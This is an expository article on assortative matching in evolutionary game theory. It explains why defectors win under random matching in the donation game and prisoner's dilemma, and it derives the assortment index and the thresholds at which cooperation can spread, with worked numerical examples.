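# Assortative Matching and the Evolution of Cooperation, with Models of Subjective Belief about Matching

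## Why defectors win when partners are drawn at random

In evolutionary game theory, assortative matching means that individuals meet others who behave as they do more often than they would by chance. The idea is part of the study of how cooperation evolves. An individual who helps a partner gives something up, while one who accepts help without returning it does not, so helpers should leave fewer descendants, or attract fewer imitators, than those who exploit them. Yet helping is common. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008), a survey of the field's mathematics, gives examples including musk oxen defending their young against wolves, yeast cells releasing enzymes outside the cell, human pension plans, and fisheries.

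Assortment is one way cooperation can evolve, because helpers who mostly meet other helpers also receive most of the help. When players can think about whom they are likely to meet, we can also ask what they believe about matching and whether those beliefs give them any reason to cooperate. Both topics build on the case without assortment, in which cooperation dies out.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the donation game

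The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, at the Rand Corporation, had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker came up with the prison story to explain the game to an audience of psychologists. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both keep silent.

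Each player gets a payoff of R (for reward) when both cooperate and P (for punishment) when both defect. When only one cooperates, the defector gets T (for temptation) and the cooperator gets S (for sucker). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Defecting then earns T instead of R against a cooperator and P instead of S against a defector. Because defection earns more in both cases, it strictly dominates cooperation.

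A simpler version, the donation game, has only two numbers in it. A cooperator pays a cost c and its partner gains a benefit b, with b greater than c. A defector pays nothing and gives nothing. With b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs to the player on the left are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = b − c = 2 | S = −c = −1 |
| Defect | T = b = 3 | P = 0 |

Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by exactly 1 in either column (2 instead of 3, or −1 instead of 0). Not every prisoner's dilemma has this property, which is equivalent to R + P = S + T, and Traulsen and Hauert warn that the donation game is a special case for that reason. But it also describes ordinary exchanges. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, two people each own a cap and would prefer the other's, and handing over one's own cap is the same loss whether or not the other cap arrives. Researchers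 still treat the donation game as the benchmark for models of how cooperation evolves, as in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026).

### Games without reasoning

So far the players have been two people working out what to do. *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973) used the same mathematics to explain why animals of one species so often fight with restraint. Male snakes of many species, for example, wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer bucks refuse to strike an opponent that has turned away. The paper treated a strategy as a trait an animal has, and a payoff as the contribution a contest makes to the animal's reproductive success.

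In the population reading of the donation game, a large population contains cooperators and defectors in shares x and 1 − x. Individuals meet in pairs, and their payoffs add to a base level of fitness, so a payoff of −1 means fewer offspring than usual. Offspring inherit their parent's strategy, and the new generation repeats the process.

Inheritance can be cultural instead of genetic. *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics* (Taylor and Jonker, 1978) allows for both. Either the fitter individuals have more offspring, or individuals tend to switch to whatever strategy is doing well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) credits Karl Schlag with a copying rule that players can follow without knowing what game they are in. Each player picks another at random and compares their payoffs from the last round. If the other did better, the player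 adopts the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference.

Defection can spread in such a population without anyone noticing that it dominates. Its success depends on how much defectors earn on average compared with cooperators, and that depends on whom each type meets.

### Evolutionary stability and the replicator dynamics

Maynard Smith and Price introduced a test for whether a strategy can hold its ground. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone has it, no rare mutant does better. Write E(I, J) for the payoff to strategy I against strategy J. Then I is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy J,

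E(I, I) > E(J, I), or else E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

The part after "or else" deals with ties. A mutant that does exactly as well as the residents can become more common by chance until mutants start to meet one another. To keep them from spreading further, residents must then do better against mutants than mutants do against each other.

The donation game has no tied payoffs. Defection is stable because a lone cooperator among defectors earns −1, while the defectors earn 0. Cooperation is unstable because a lone defector among cooperators earns 3, while the cooperators earn 2.

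This test depends on how partners are matched. To check whether a strategy is stable, Maynard Smith and Price read down one column of their payoff table, because in a population made up almost entirely of one type, an animal of any type will almost always face that type. A rare mutant therefore practically never meets another mutant. This holds if partners meet at random, but it would not if mutants grew up side by side and met each other.

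Stability concerns a population that is already nearly uniform. For mixed populations Taylor and Jonker supplied an equation of motion, now known as the replicator dynamics. They assumed that each individual keeps one strategy for life, that its offspring use the same strategy, and that its payoff is its rate of reproduction. A strategy's share then grows when its average payoff exceeds the population average, and shrinks when it falls short. For cooperators,

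dx/dt = x [π(C) − π̄],

where π(C) is the average payoff of cooperators and π̄ is the average over everyone. Since π̄ = xπ(C) + (1 − x)π(D), the right-hand side equals x(1 − x)[π(C) − π(D)]. The factor x(1 − x) is positive in any mixed population, so the direction of change depends only on which type earns more.

The two approaches agree in games with only two strategies, like the one here, but can disagree in games with three or more. Taylor and Jonker built one with a stable equilibrium that fails Maynard Smith and Price's test.

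### The proof

Under random matching every individual meets a cooperator with probability x and a defector with probability 1 − x. A cooperator pays c in every encounter and receives b when its partner cooperates:

π(C) = x(b − c) + (1 − x)(−c) = bx − c.

A defector pays nothing and receives b just as often:

π(D) = xb + (1 − x)·0 = bx.

The difference π(C) − π(D) is −c. Defectors lead by exactly the cost of cooperating, whatever the value of x. With b = 3 and c = 1 the payoffs look like this:

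| Share of cooperators x | Cooperators earn | Defectors earn | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 1.8 |

Both types earn more in the lower rows of the table, where cooperators are more common, but defectors earn more than cooperators in every row. Selection favours whichever type earns more within a row, so the population moves up the table and the average payoff, (b − c)x, falls towards zero. A defector among 90 per cent cooperators earns 2.7. Once its descendants have taken over, they earn almost nothing, although each would earn 2 if they all cooperated.

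With the lead fixed at c, the replicator equation becomes dx/dt = −cx(1 − x), which Traulsen and Hauert solve exactly:

x(t) = x(0) / [x(0) + (1 − x(0))e^(ct)].

Put another way, the ratio of cooperators to defectors shrinks by the factor e^(−ct). A large head start doesn't buy much time. Suppose cooperators begin at 95 per cent, outnumbering defectors nineteen to one. With c = 1 they are down to half after about 2.9 units of time and to 1 per cent after about 7.5. *Prisoner's Dilemma on Real Social Networks* (2020) reports a numerical run from the same 95 per cent start, and there too defectors take over the whole population. (Strictly, the share of cooperators only approaches zero. And a population with no defectors at all would stay as it was, until the first defector appeared.)

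The benefit b has dropped out of the equation. Raising it from 3 to 300 would make universal cooperation much better for everyone but would not slow the decline of cooperators, because under random matching defectors receive as much of the extra benefit as cooperators do.

In the donation game, defectors lead cooperators by the same amount at every x. With other prisoner's dilemma payoffs, the lead can vary with x, but cooperators still earn less because both bracketed terms in π(C) − π(D) = x(R − T) + (1 − x)(S − P) are negative. *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* (2013) compares four two-strategy games under random matching and finds the prisoner's dilemma the least favorable to cooperation. In the snowdrift game, for instance, S is larger than P, so a player facing a defector does better to cooperate, and random matching leaves a stable mixture of the two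 types.

The result also holds in finite populations. In a small one, random matching is even slightly worse for cooperators, because nobody can be their own partner. With i cooperators among N players, a cooperator has i − 1 possible cooperating partners and a defector has i. The defectors' lead therefore rises from c to c + b/(N − 1), which is about 1.03 for N = 100. A lone cooperator in a finite population may still take over by chance, with probability 1/N if there is no selection. Traulsen and Hauert show that weak selection lowers this probability. The probability goes to zero when selection is very strong.

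### The assumption that does the work

Traulsen and Hauert conclude from these results that cooperation cannot evolve "from individual selection alone", which is a little too strong. The proof holds only if cooperators and defectors are equally likely to meet a cooperator. That assumption puts the same x in both payoff formulas, so the benefits cancel and only the cost remains.

Random matching is a modelling choice, which the Stanford Encyclopedia presents as an assumption about the population. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Hauert (2025), in *Positive and negative selective assortment*, call it the standard model but note that many scholars think such conditions are probably rare in nature. Offspring often live near their parents, people copy their neighbours, and some animals can choose which others they interact with.

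Assortative matching leaves the payoffs unchanged but makes a cooperator more likely than a defector to meet a cooperator, so more of the benefit of cooperation goes to cooperators. The difference between the two probabilities is the index of assortativity. In the extreme case, where everyone meets only their own type, cooperators earn 2 and defectors earn 0, so cooperators spread from any starting share above zero.

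Defection still strictly dominates in that population, since a cooperator who switched to defection after its partner's move was fixed would gain 1. Selection, however, depends on the average earnings of cooperators and defectors, whose partners may differ. Under random matching, the two groups have the same partners on average, so both dominance and selection favour defection.

Cooperators can survive even when partners are drawn at random if players can respond to a partner's past actions, which they learn about through repeated meetings or reputation. The strategies are then more complicated than "always cooperate" and "always defect".

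Neighbouring fields use nearly the same terms for different things. In biology, assortative mating ordinarily means that sexual partners resemble each other in some trait, such as body size, whether or not they play any game with each other. Izquierdo and colleagues note that game theorists also use "assortative mating" for encounters between players with the same strategy. Economists who study marriage and labour markets speak of assortative matching when people or firms pair off by rank, as when the most productive workers join the most productive firms. They ask who ends up with whom and how the pair divides the gains. In an evolutionary game, the relevant similarity is in strategy, and the question is which strategy becomes more common.

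## How the matching probability is defined and measured

Under assortative matching the chance of meeting a cooperator depends on one's own strategy, so we need two numbers in place of the single share x. Let p be the probability that a cooperator's partner is a cooperator, and q the probability that a defector's partner is a cooperator. The index of assortativity is the difference:

α = p − q.

Bergstrom (2001), in *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation*, defined the index for a population whose members are "hardwired" to cooperate or defect and who meet through some random process. The index describes only the resulting pattern of meetings and does not specify the process that produces it.

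Comparing the chances of meeting a defector gives the same difference, p − q, because the chance is 1 − q for a defector and 1 − p for a cooperator.

### Counting mixed meetings from both sides

Both probabilities usually change with x, but they can't change independently. Suppose everyone has one partner. Each meeting between a cooperator and a defector then involves exactly one of each, so we must get the same total whether we go through the cooperators and count those with a defecting partner or go through the defectors and count those with a cooperating one. As shares of the population, these two counts give the balance condition

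x(1 − p) = (1 − x)q.

Sobkowicz (2003), in *Comments on Evolution of Cooperation*, restates Bergstrom's derivation of p and q from this equation. Multiplying out gives x − xp = q − xq, and so q = x − x(p − q). Since p − q is α,

q = (1 − α)x and p = α + (1 − α)x.

Once we know x and α, we know everyone's chances. Take 1,000 individuals, 200 of them cooperators, with α = 0.25. Then p = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.40 and q = 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15, and the partners work out as follows:

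| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| 200 cooperators | 80 | 120 |
| 800 defectors | 120 | 680 |

The two entries for mixed meetings must be equal, and both are 120. There are 40 pairs of two cooperators, 120 mixed pairs and 340 pairs of two defectors.

Random matching would have produced about 160 mixed pairs out of 500, since 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Assortment has reduced that number by a quarter, which is the value of α. In general, α is also the fraction of the mixed pairs expected under random matching that are missing, because the balance condition makes the share of mixed pairs 2x(1 − x)(1 − α).

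In the example, where α = 0.25, cooperators meet their own type 40 per cent of the time and defectors 85 per cent of the time. So α is not the probability of meeting one's own type, though it is easily misread that way. Defectors would meet each other 80 per cent of the time even under random matching, because they make up 80 per cent of the population.

### The two-pool model

The index can vary with x, but for simplicity most models use a matching process that keeps it constant. In the two-pool model, an individual meets someone of its own type with probability α, and otherwise meets a random member of the whole population, who may also be of its own type. A cooperator therefore meets a cooperator with probability α + (1 − α)x, and a defector meets a cooperator with probability (1 − α)x. These are the formulas above with a constant α.

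We can also picture the pools as groups of people. With α = 0.25, a representative 250 of the 1,000 individuals pair off with their own type, giving 25 pairs of cooperators and 100 pairs of defectors. The other 750 pair off at random, giving 15 pairs of cooperators, 120 mixed pairs and 240 pairs of defectors. The totals are again 40, 120 and 340.

When α = 0, the first pool is empty and matching is random. When α = 1, everyone is in the first pool, so cooperators meet only cooperators and defectors meet only defectors.

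Izquierdo and colleagues show that average payoffs in the two-pool model are the same as under random matching in a modified game. In that game, each entry in the payoff table is α times what the strategy earns against itself plus 1 − α times the original entry. In the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and α = 0.25, mutual cooperation still yields 2 and mutual defection 0, but cooperating against a defector yields −0.25 instead of −1, and defecting against a cooperator yields 2.25 instead of 3. Modelers can therefore build assortment into the payoffs and keep using the mathematics of random matching.

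The process is older than Bergstrom's index. *Assortment and the evolution of cooperation in a Moran process* (Cooney, Allen and Veller, 2015) traces it to the biologist Alan Grafen, who used it in 1979. In 1971 William Hamilton had worked out, for several particular games, which type selection favours in a population with the same pattern of meetings. In 1982 Ilan Eshel and Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza asked how the parameter affects the evolutionary stability of cooperation and defection. They also distinguished two sources of assortment. Individuals with different strategies may be in different surroundings, or individuals may choose among the partners they meet.

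Bergstrom's addition was to start from p and q, which let him calculate the index for situations as different as games between relatives and games between strangers who read each other's imperfect signals. He published the paper in a journal in 2003. In 2013 he compared the two-pool process with a "strangers in the night" process, in which people meet at random and are more likely to accept partners similar to themselves.

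The two-pool model has since become the usual choice. *The evolution of zero-sum and positive-sum worldviews*, for example, calls it a "standard approach". Different papers write the model's parameter as α, r, m, ρ or p.

### Wright's F and relatedness

Sewall Wright's F-statistic, or coefficient of inbreeding, is a much older equivalent of α from population genetics. An animal or plant with two copies of each gene is treated as a pair, and two variants of a gene take the place of cooperators and defectors. F is the proportion by which inbreeding lowers the share of individuals with one copy of each variant, compared with random mating. For example, if one variant makes up 20 per cent of all copies, random mating should give 32 per cent mixed individuals. If only 24 per cent are mixed, F = 0.25. Izquierdo and colleagues credit Bergstrom with the proof that F and α are equal when everyone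 has exactly one partner.

Relatedness leads to the same formula as the two-pool model, with Hamilton's relatedness r in place of α. Relatedness enters Hamilton's rule, the condition under which helping relatives spreads. *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation* describes r as the probability that a gene copy picked from the helper is identical by descent to one in the recipient, meaning that both come from the same ancestral copy. If an organism has a single copy of each gene, and one gene determines whether it cooperates, then with probability r its partner has inherited the same copy and so has the same strategy. Otherwise the partner's copy is in effect a random draw from the population.

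Biologists now often define relatedness statistically rather than by ancestry. Each individual and its partner score 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, and relatedness is the slope of a straight line fitted to predict the partner's score from the individual's own. The slope equals the average partner score among cooperators minus the average among defectors, or p − q. Zhang and Hui (2011), in *Eco-Evolutionary Feedback and the Invasion of Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, write it as the covariance of the two scores divided by the variance of the first. In the example of 1,000 individuals, the covariance is 0.08 − 0.2² = 0.04 and the variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the slope is again 0.25. For larger groups, *Mobility can promote the evolution of cooperation via emergent self-assortment dynamics* replaces the partner's score with the average score of everyone else in the group.

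The statistical definition is broader than the definition by descent, because cooperators who seek each other out raise the slope even if they share no recent ancestor.

*Redefining Fitness* (2025) uses the same difference, p − q, and points out that the ordinary replicator equation fixes it at zero. Relatedness stays at zero even if the game has more players, a continuous range of strategies or different roles, as long as matching remains random.

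### Estimating the index from observed pairs

Suppose a researcher observes 500 pairs, of which 40 have two cooperators, 120 are mixed and 340 have two defectors. The 40 pairs contain 80 cooperators and the mixed pairs another 120, so x is 200 out of 1,000, or 0.20. Of the 200 cooperators, 80 had a cooperating partner, so the estimate of p is 0.40. Of the 800 defectors, 120 had a cooperating partner, so the estimate of q is 0.15. The estimated index, p − q, is 0.25. *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule* gives an equivalent formula that uses only the shares of the three kinds of pair. The index is the share of all-cooperator pairs minus x², all divided by x(1 − x), which here is (0.08 − 0.04)/0.16 = 0.25.

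If the pairs are independent draws from a much larger population, the estimate from a thousand individuals has a standard error of about 0.05. With only 50 pairs, the standard error would be about 0.16, so a researcher who found 0.25 could not be confident that there was any assortment.

*Evolution of non-kin cooperation* reports on two populations of wild guppies, one living under high predation and one under low. The researchers mapped which fish associated with which and tested whether fish with social ties were alike in cooperativeness. They found significant assortment under high predation and none under low. The result depended somewhat on how they defined a tie. When they took the strength of associations into account, females in the high-predation population showed clear assortment and males only a tendency towards it. When they considered only whether two fish associated at all,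 both sexes showed assortment.

Even a precise estimate of the index at one value of x does not show what the index would be at another. Evolutionary models require this information because x changes as selection proceeds. *Models of Assortative Matching* (Bergstrom, 2012) addresses the statistical side of this problem with two models. One corresponds closely to Wright's F, and in the other people meet at random but are more likely to pair up with their own type.

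The two can diverge. Suppose people accept every partner of their own type but only one in three of the other type. If equal numbers of cooperators and defectors are looking for partners, three eighths of the pairs that form have two cooperators, a quarter are mixed and three eighths have two defectors. The index is then 0.5. As the share of cooperators changes, this process doesn't keep the index constant, but it does keep λ constant, another measure of assortment, which *The causal meaning of Hamilton’s rule* compares with relatedness. λ is the square of half the share of mixed pairs, divided by the product of the other two shares. It equals 1 under random matching and 0 when nobody meets the other type. Here it is 1/9, the square of the one-in-three acceptance rate.

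Now let cooperators rise from half to three quarters of the individuals in pairs:

| | Index α | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators are half | 0.50 | 1/9 ≈ 0.111 |
| Cooperators are three quarters, two-pool model | 0.50 | 3/35 ≈ 0.086 |
| Cooperators are three quarters, same acceptance rates | about 0.45 | 1/9 ≈ 0.111 |

"The same amount of assortment" can therefore mean two things, and the difference matters in a dispute over whether Hamilton's rule describes causes. One way to defend the causal reading is to consider what would happen if an individual switched strategy while the pattern of assortment, measured by λ, stayed fixed. *The causal meaning of Hamilton’s rule* calls the choice to hold λ fixed the hardest premise of this defence to justify, since one could hold relatedness fixed instead.

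The researcher's 500 pairs are equally consistent with a two-pool process with α = 0.25 and with a population whose members accept about half of the other-type partners they meet. Only observations at different values of x could distinguish the two.

### Negative values

If cooperators meet cooperators less often than defectors do, α is negative. This can happen at a particular x. For example, if 20 per cent of the population are cooperators and each has a defecting partner, then p = 0, a quarter of the defectors have a cooperating partner, and α = −0.25.

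The index can't go below −0.25 when cooperators are 20 per cent of the population, because p would have to be negative. When they are 1 per cent, the floor is about −0.01. When the population is evenly split, it is −1, and every pair is mixed. The floor approaches zero as either type becomes rare, so the index can't have the same negative value at every x if meetings balance. Izquierdo and colleagues credit the proof for two strategies to Jensen and Rigos (2018) and extend it to any number of strategies.

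Izquierdo and colleagues also try other ways of adapting the two-pool model to negative assortment. If everyone had a fixed chance of meeting a different type, then with three or more strategies, the payoff of a strategy that nearly everyone uses would jump when the few remaining individuals switched from one alternative to another, however few they were. Pairing off part of the population to make as many mixed pairs as possible works for two strategies but causes similar jumps with three. Dropping the balance condition allows a constant negative index, but it also lets individuals meet a type that doesn't exist in the population. Izquierdo and colleagues therefore model negative assortment by letting individuals choose from a small sample of possible partners.

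### Unequal numbers of meetings

The balance condition assumes that everyone has the same number of meetings that count. When the condition fails, a positive index no longer guarantees that both types meet their own kind more often than chance would predict. In an example from Izquierdo and colleagues, half the population is of each type, p is 0.7 and q is 0.6, so the index is 0.1. Cooperators meet their own type 70 per cent of the time, but defectors meet theirs only 40 per cent of the time. The index is still positive because it equals the cooperators' excess over one half, 0.2, minus the defectors' shortfall, 0.1.

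Figures like these could arise if cooperators had twice as many meetings as defectors. Suppose 50 cooperators have two meetings a day each and 50 defectors have one. The cooperators take part 100 times, 30 of them with defectors, and the defectors take part 50 times, 30 of them with cooperators, so the two counts of mixed meetings agree. Cooperators fill two thirds of the places in all meetings, so a defector who met people at random would meet a cooperator 67 per cent of the time, rather than 60. Relative to how often each type takes part in meetings, both types favour their own kind, but relative to their shares of the population, which the replicator equation tracks, only cooperators do.

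The index can also differ from the matching probability when some individuals meet nobody. Zhang and Hui modelled a habitat in which some sites are empty. An individual meets its own type with probability m, and otherwise tries a random site, which may be empty. If a fraction d of the sites is occupied, the index among meetings that do take place is m/[m + (1 − m)d]. In a full habitat this equals m. With m = 0.25 and half the sites empty, it rises to 0.4, because empty sites prevent some random meetings but no assortative ones.

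### A partner for a lone mutant

In the two-pool model, p never falls below α, even when x is zero. A single cooperator entering a population of defectors therefore has a probability α of meeting another cooperator, although no other exists. Izquierdo and colleagues consider this probably the model's main drawback. It is awkward because tests of evolutionary stability deal with exactly this case of a rare newcomer.

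Whether this is a problem depends on the matching process that the number describes. If a mutation arises in a parent who passes it on to several offspring, the mutants can be a tiny fraction of a large population and still often meet their siblings. Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, build their definition around this case. They let the degree of assortment vary with the mutants' share of the population and require only that it have a limit as that share approaches zero. This limit, which they call the index of assortativity, is the probability that a very rare mutant meets another mutant, so it always lies between 0 and 1. Cooney and colleagues use the two-pool process in a finite population, where the problem is harder to ignore. They suggest a population living in nests as one setting for the process, with the parameter measuring how often nest-mates interact.

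The model does not hold if people have to find each other. With the fixed acceptance rates described earlier, a rare cooperator hardly ever meets another, and its chance of having a cooperating partner falls to zero as x does. The index among rare mutants is then zero, even if it is large when both types are common. A researcher who measured α in such a mixed population and used it in a two-pool model would greatly overestimate the prospects of the first cooperators.

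### What the partners have in common

So far, partners have resembled each other in strategy. They might instead share a preference, a belief or a group label, and an index measured for one of these may not hold for another.

In Alger and Weibull's model, individuals are more likely to meet others with the same preferences, perhaps because they inherited them from a common ancestor or went to the same school. They then choose a strategy. If people with different preferences choose different strategies, assortment by preference is also assortment by strategy. But they may behave identically, in which case assortment by preference does not make cooperators more likely to meet each other. In *The evolution of zero-sum and positive-sum worldviews*, partners tend to share a belief about whether their environment rewards cooperation.

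Matching by strategy can also differ from matching by action. *Strategy assortativity and the evolution of parochialism* (Bilancini, Boncinelli and Tampieri, 2024) studies people who may treat members of different cultural groups differently. In its illustration, those who want to cooperate with Christians but not with Muslims tend to go to a church, whatever their own religion, and so tend to meet each other. If a Christian and a Muslim who both follow this strategy meet, the Muslim cooperates and the Christian defects.

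Group labels are the easiest to observe but can be the least informative. If two groups of equal size never mix, and cooperators make up 30 per cent of one and 10 per cent of the other, the index measured by group label is 1. Cooperators meet a cooperator 25 per cent of the time and defectors do so 18.75 per cent of the time, so α measured by strategy is only 0.0625. If both groups had 20 per cent cooperators, α would be zero. Complete segregation helps cooperators only to the extent that the groups differ in their share of cooperators.

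## How much assortment cooperators need

Assortment gives cooperators more of the benefits of cooperation, but they still pay all of its costs. With p and q as the chances that a cooperator and a defector meet a cooperator, average payoffs in the donation game are

π(C) = pb − c and π(D) = qb,

so cooperators lead by (p − q)b − c, which is αb − c. They earn more than defectors when

α > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators earn more than defectors only if the index exceeds one third, meaning that more than a third of the mixed pairs expected under random matching are missing. In the population of 1,000 with α = 0.25, cooperators earn less than defectors. Cooperators have a cooperating partner 40 per cent of the time and earn 3 × 0.40 − 1 = 0.20, while defectors have a cooperating partner 15 per cent of the time and earn 3 × 0.15 = 0.45.

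### One threshold in the donation game

If α is constant, the payoff difference between cooperators and defectors, αb − c, does not depend on the share of cooperators x. Unless αb = c, the same type earns more at every x, and any population that starts with both types moves towards all cooperation if αb > c or all defection if αb < c. If αb = c, both types earn the same and selection leaves every mixture unchanged.

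The replicator equation becomes dx/dt = (αb − c)x(1 − x), and over time t the ratio of cooperators to defectors is multiplied by e^((αb − c)t). With α = 0.5, cooperators grow from 1 per cent to half of the population in about 9.2 units of time. With α = 0.25, they decline, taking about 11.8 units to fall from 95 per cent to half, compared with 2.9 under random matching (α = 0).

Raising the benefit b from 3 to 300 did not help cooperators under random matching, but with assortment it lowers the assortment threshold from 1/3 to 1/300.

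Iyer and Killingback (2020), in *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Assortative Interactions*, tested the threshold in simulations of 10,000 individuals, half of them cooperators at the start. At each step, two individuals each played one game, either with a partner of their own type or with a random partner. The first was more likely to copy the second's strategy the more the second's payoff exceeded its own. The simulated populations ended up almost exactly where the formula predicts, and a different copying rule gave essentially the same results. Iyer and Killingback don't present this result as especially new, and many earlier papers had reached it in other forms.

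The condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, under which helping a relative spreads when rb > c, where r is relatedness. The two coincide when α equals r and the partner's action doesn't affect b or c.

*Evolution of Social Behavior* (Bergstrom 2002) gives a case where α does equal r. If each child copies the behaviour of one parent, chosen at random, and parents do not pair up by behaviour, α between full siblings is 1/2, which is also their relatedness. Helping a full sibling then spreads if the benefit is more than twice the cost. The benefit must be more than four times the cost for half siblings, whose relatedness is 1/4, and more than eight times for first cousins, whose relatedness is 1/8. With b = 3 and c = 1, selection favours helping full siblings but not half siblings.

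If partners also resemble each other for reasons other than descent, α can be larger than relatedness calculated from a family tree. Cooperation can then spread where Hamilton's rule, using family-tree relatedness, predicts that it won't. Defining relatedness statistically removes this discrepancy. The requirement that b and c stay the same is harder to relax, because in most prisoner's dilemmas the cost of cooperating depends on what the partner does.

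### Two thresholds in other prisoner's dilemmas

With general payoffs and a constant α, the cooperators' lead is

π(C) − π(D) = α(R − P) + (1 − α)[x(R − T) + (1 − x)(S − P)].

The first term comes from the assortative meetings, where cooperators earn R and defectors earn P. The second comes from the random meetings. The expression in square brackets is cooperators' expected payoff minus defectors' under random matching, which is negative in every prisoner's dilemma. Assortment helps cooperators because it replaces some random meetings, where they do worse than defectors, with assortative ones, where they do better.

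Since x now appears in the formula, we have to look at both ends of its range. When cooperators are very rare, x is close to zero and the lead is α(R − P) − (1 − α)(P − S). This is positive, so that cooperators can invade a population of defectors, when

α > (P − S)/(R − S).

When defectors are very rare, x is close to one and the lead is α(R − P) − (1 − α)(T − R). Cooperators can keep defectors out when

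α > (T − R)/(T − P).

Both fractions are a cost divided by a benefit. In (P − S)/(R − S), the cost is what a player gives up by cooperating with a defector, and the benefit is what a cooperator gains from having a cooperating partner. In (T − R)/(T − P), the cost is what a player gives up by cooperating with a cooperator, and the benefit is what a defector gains from having a cooperating partner. In the donation game, both costs are c and both benefits are b, so the two fractions give the same threshold, c/b.

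Take the prisoner's dilemma with T, R, P, S = 5, 3, 1, 0. Cooperators can invade when α exceeds (1 − 0)/(3 − 0) = 1/3, but they can keep defectors out only when it exceeds (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2. Between these values each type can invade the other, and the population settles at a mixture. The lead is 2α − (1 − α)(1 + x), which is zero at

x = (3α − 1)/(1 − α).

For α = 0.4 this gives x = 1/3. Cooperators earn more than defectors and increase when their share is below 1/3, and earn less and decrease when it is above 1/3, so the mixture is stable. This happens because cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 against a defector but by 2 against a cooperator, so the average loss from cooperating grows as cooperators become more common.

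If the payoffs are instead 4, 3, 1 and −1, mutual cooperation still gives 3 and mutual defection 1, but cooperating now lowers a player's payoff by 2 against a defector and by only 1 against a cooperator. This reverses the order of the thresholds. Cooperators can keep defectors out when α exceeds (4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = 1/3, but they can invade only when it exceeds (1 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 1/2. Between these values neither type can invade the other, and the outcome depends on the starting share of cooperators. When that share is x, cooperators' average payoff exceeds defectors' by 2α − (1 − α)(2 − x). For α = 0.4 this difference is zero at x = 2/3, so cooperators take over if they start above that share and die out if they start below it.

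With α = 0.4, average payoffs in the two games are as follows:

| Share of cooperators x | 5, 3, 1, 0: cooperators | 5, 3, 1, 0: defectors | 4, 3, 1, −1: cooperators | 4, 3, 1, −1: defectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.38 | 1.24 | 0.84 | 1.18 |
| 1/3 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.40 | 1.60 |
| 2/3 | 2.40 | 2.60 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 0.9 | 2.82 | 3.16 | 2.76 | 2.62 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs determine what happens when assortment is between the two thresholds. If S + T is greater than R + P, as when T, R, P and S are 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperators and defectors coexist in a stable mixture. If S + T is smaller, as with 4, 3, 1 and −1, the starting share of cooperators determines which strategy takes over. If the sums are equal, as in the donation game, the thresholds coincide.

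Eshel and Cavalli-Sforza had already found two such levels of assortment in 1982. Cooney and colleagues report that cooperation is the only evolutionarily stable strategy above the higher level, and that defection is the only one below the lower level in a prisoner's dilemma. Between the two levels, neither strategy is stable if the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and both are stable if the payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and −1.

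When cooperation and defection are both stable, it matters how large a disturbance a cooperating population can survive. Nax and Rigos (2015), in *Assortativity evolving from social dilemmas*, measure this robustness by mixing cooperators with migrants from a population of defectors and finding the largest fraction of defectors from which cooperation still recovers. For payoffs 4, 3, 1, −1 and α = 0.4, that fraction is one third. It reaches one half at α = 3/7 (about 0.43), above which cooperation is more robust than defection.

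The average payoff also depends on α. In the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0, everyone earns 1 at α = 1/3, the threshold for cooperators to enter. The average is 1.8 at α = 0.4 and reaches 3 at α = 1/2. Nax and Rigos prove for a wider class of social dilemmas that the best average payoff a population can sustain never falls as α rises. But in the game with payoffs 4, 3, 1, −1, a population of defectors can stay at an average of 1 until α exceeds 1/2, even though a population of cooperators earning 3 each is stable once α exceeds 1/3. In that game, a modest rise in assortment could therefore have no visible effect unless something else first made cooperators common.

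### The same result as a changed game

Building assortment into the payoffs and keeping matching random gives the same two thresholds. To see why, let U(i, j) be the payoff to strategy i against strategy j, and xⱼ the share of the population that uses strategy j. In the two-pool model, the average payoff to strategy i is

αU(i, i) + (1 − α) Σⱼ xⱼU(i, j).

Since the shares xⱼ add up to one, we can move the first term inside the sum:

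Σⱼ xⱼ[αU(i, i) + (1 − α)U(i, j)].

This is the average payoff under random matching in a changed game whose entries are the expressions in square brackets, and the argument works for any number of strategies. With α = 0.4, the two prisoner's dilemmas become:

| | C against C | C against D | D against C | D against D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 as played | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Changed game | 3 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 1 |
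| 4, 3, 1, −1 as played | 3 | −1 | 4 | 1 |
| Changed game | 3 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 1 |

In the changed version of 5, 3, 1, 0, defecting is still better against a cooperator (3.4 instead of 3), but cooperating is now better against a defector (1.2 instead of 1). This is a snowdrift game, which has a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors under random matching. In the changed version of 4, 3, 1, −1, cooperating is better against a cooperator and defecting is better against a defector. This is a stag hunt, where the outcome depends on the starting share of cooperators.

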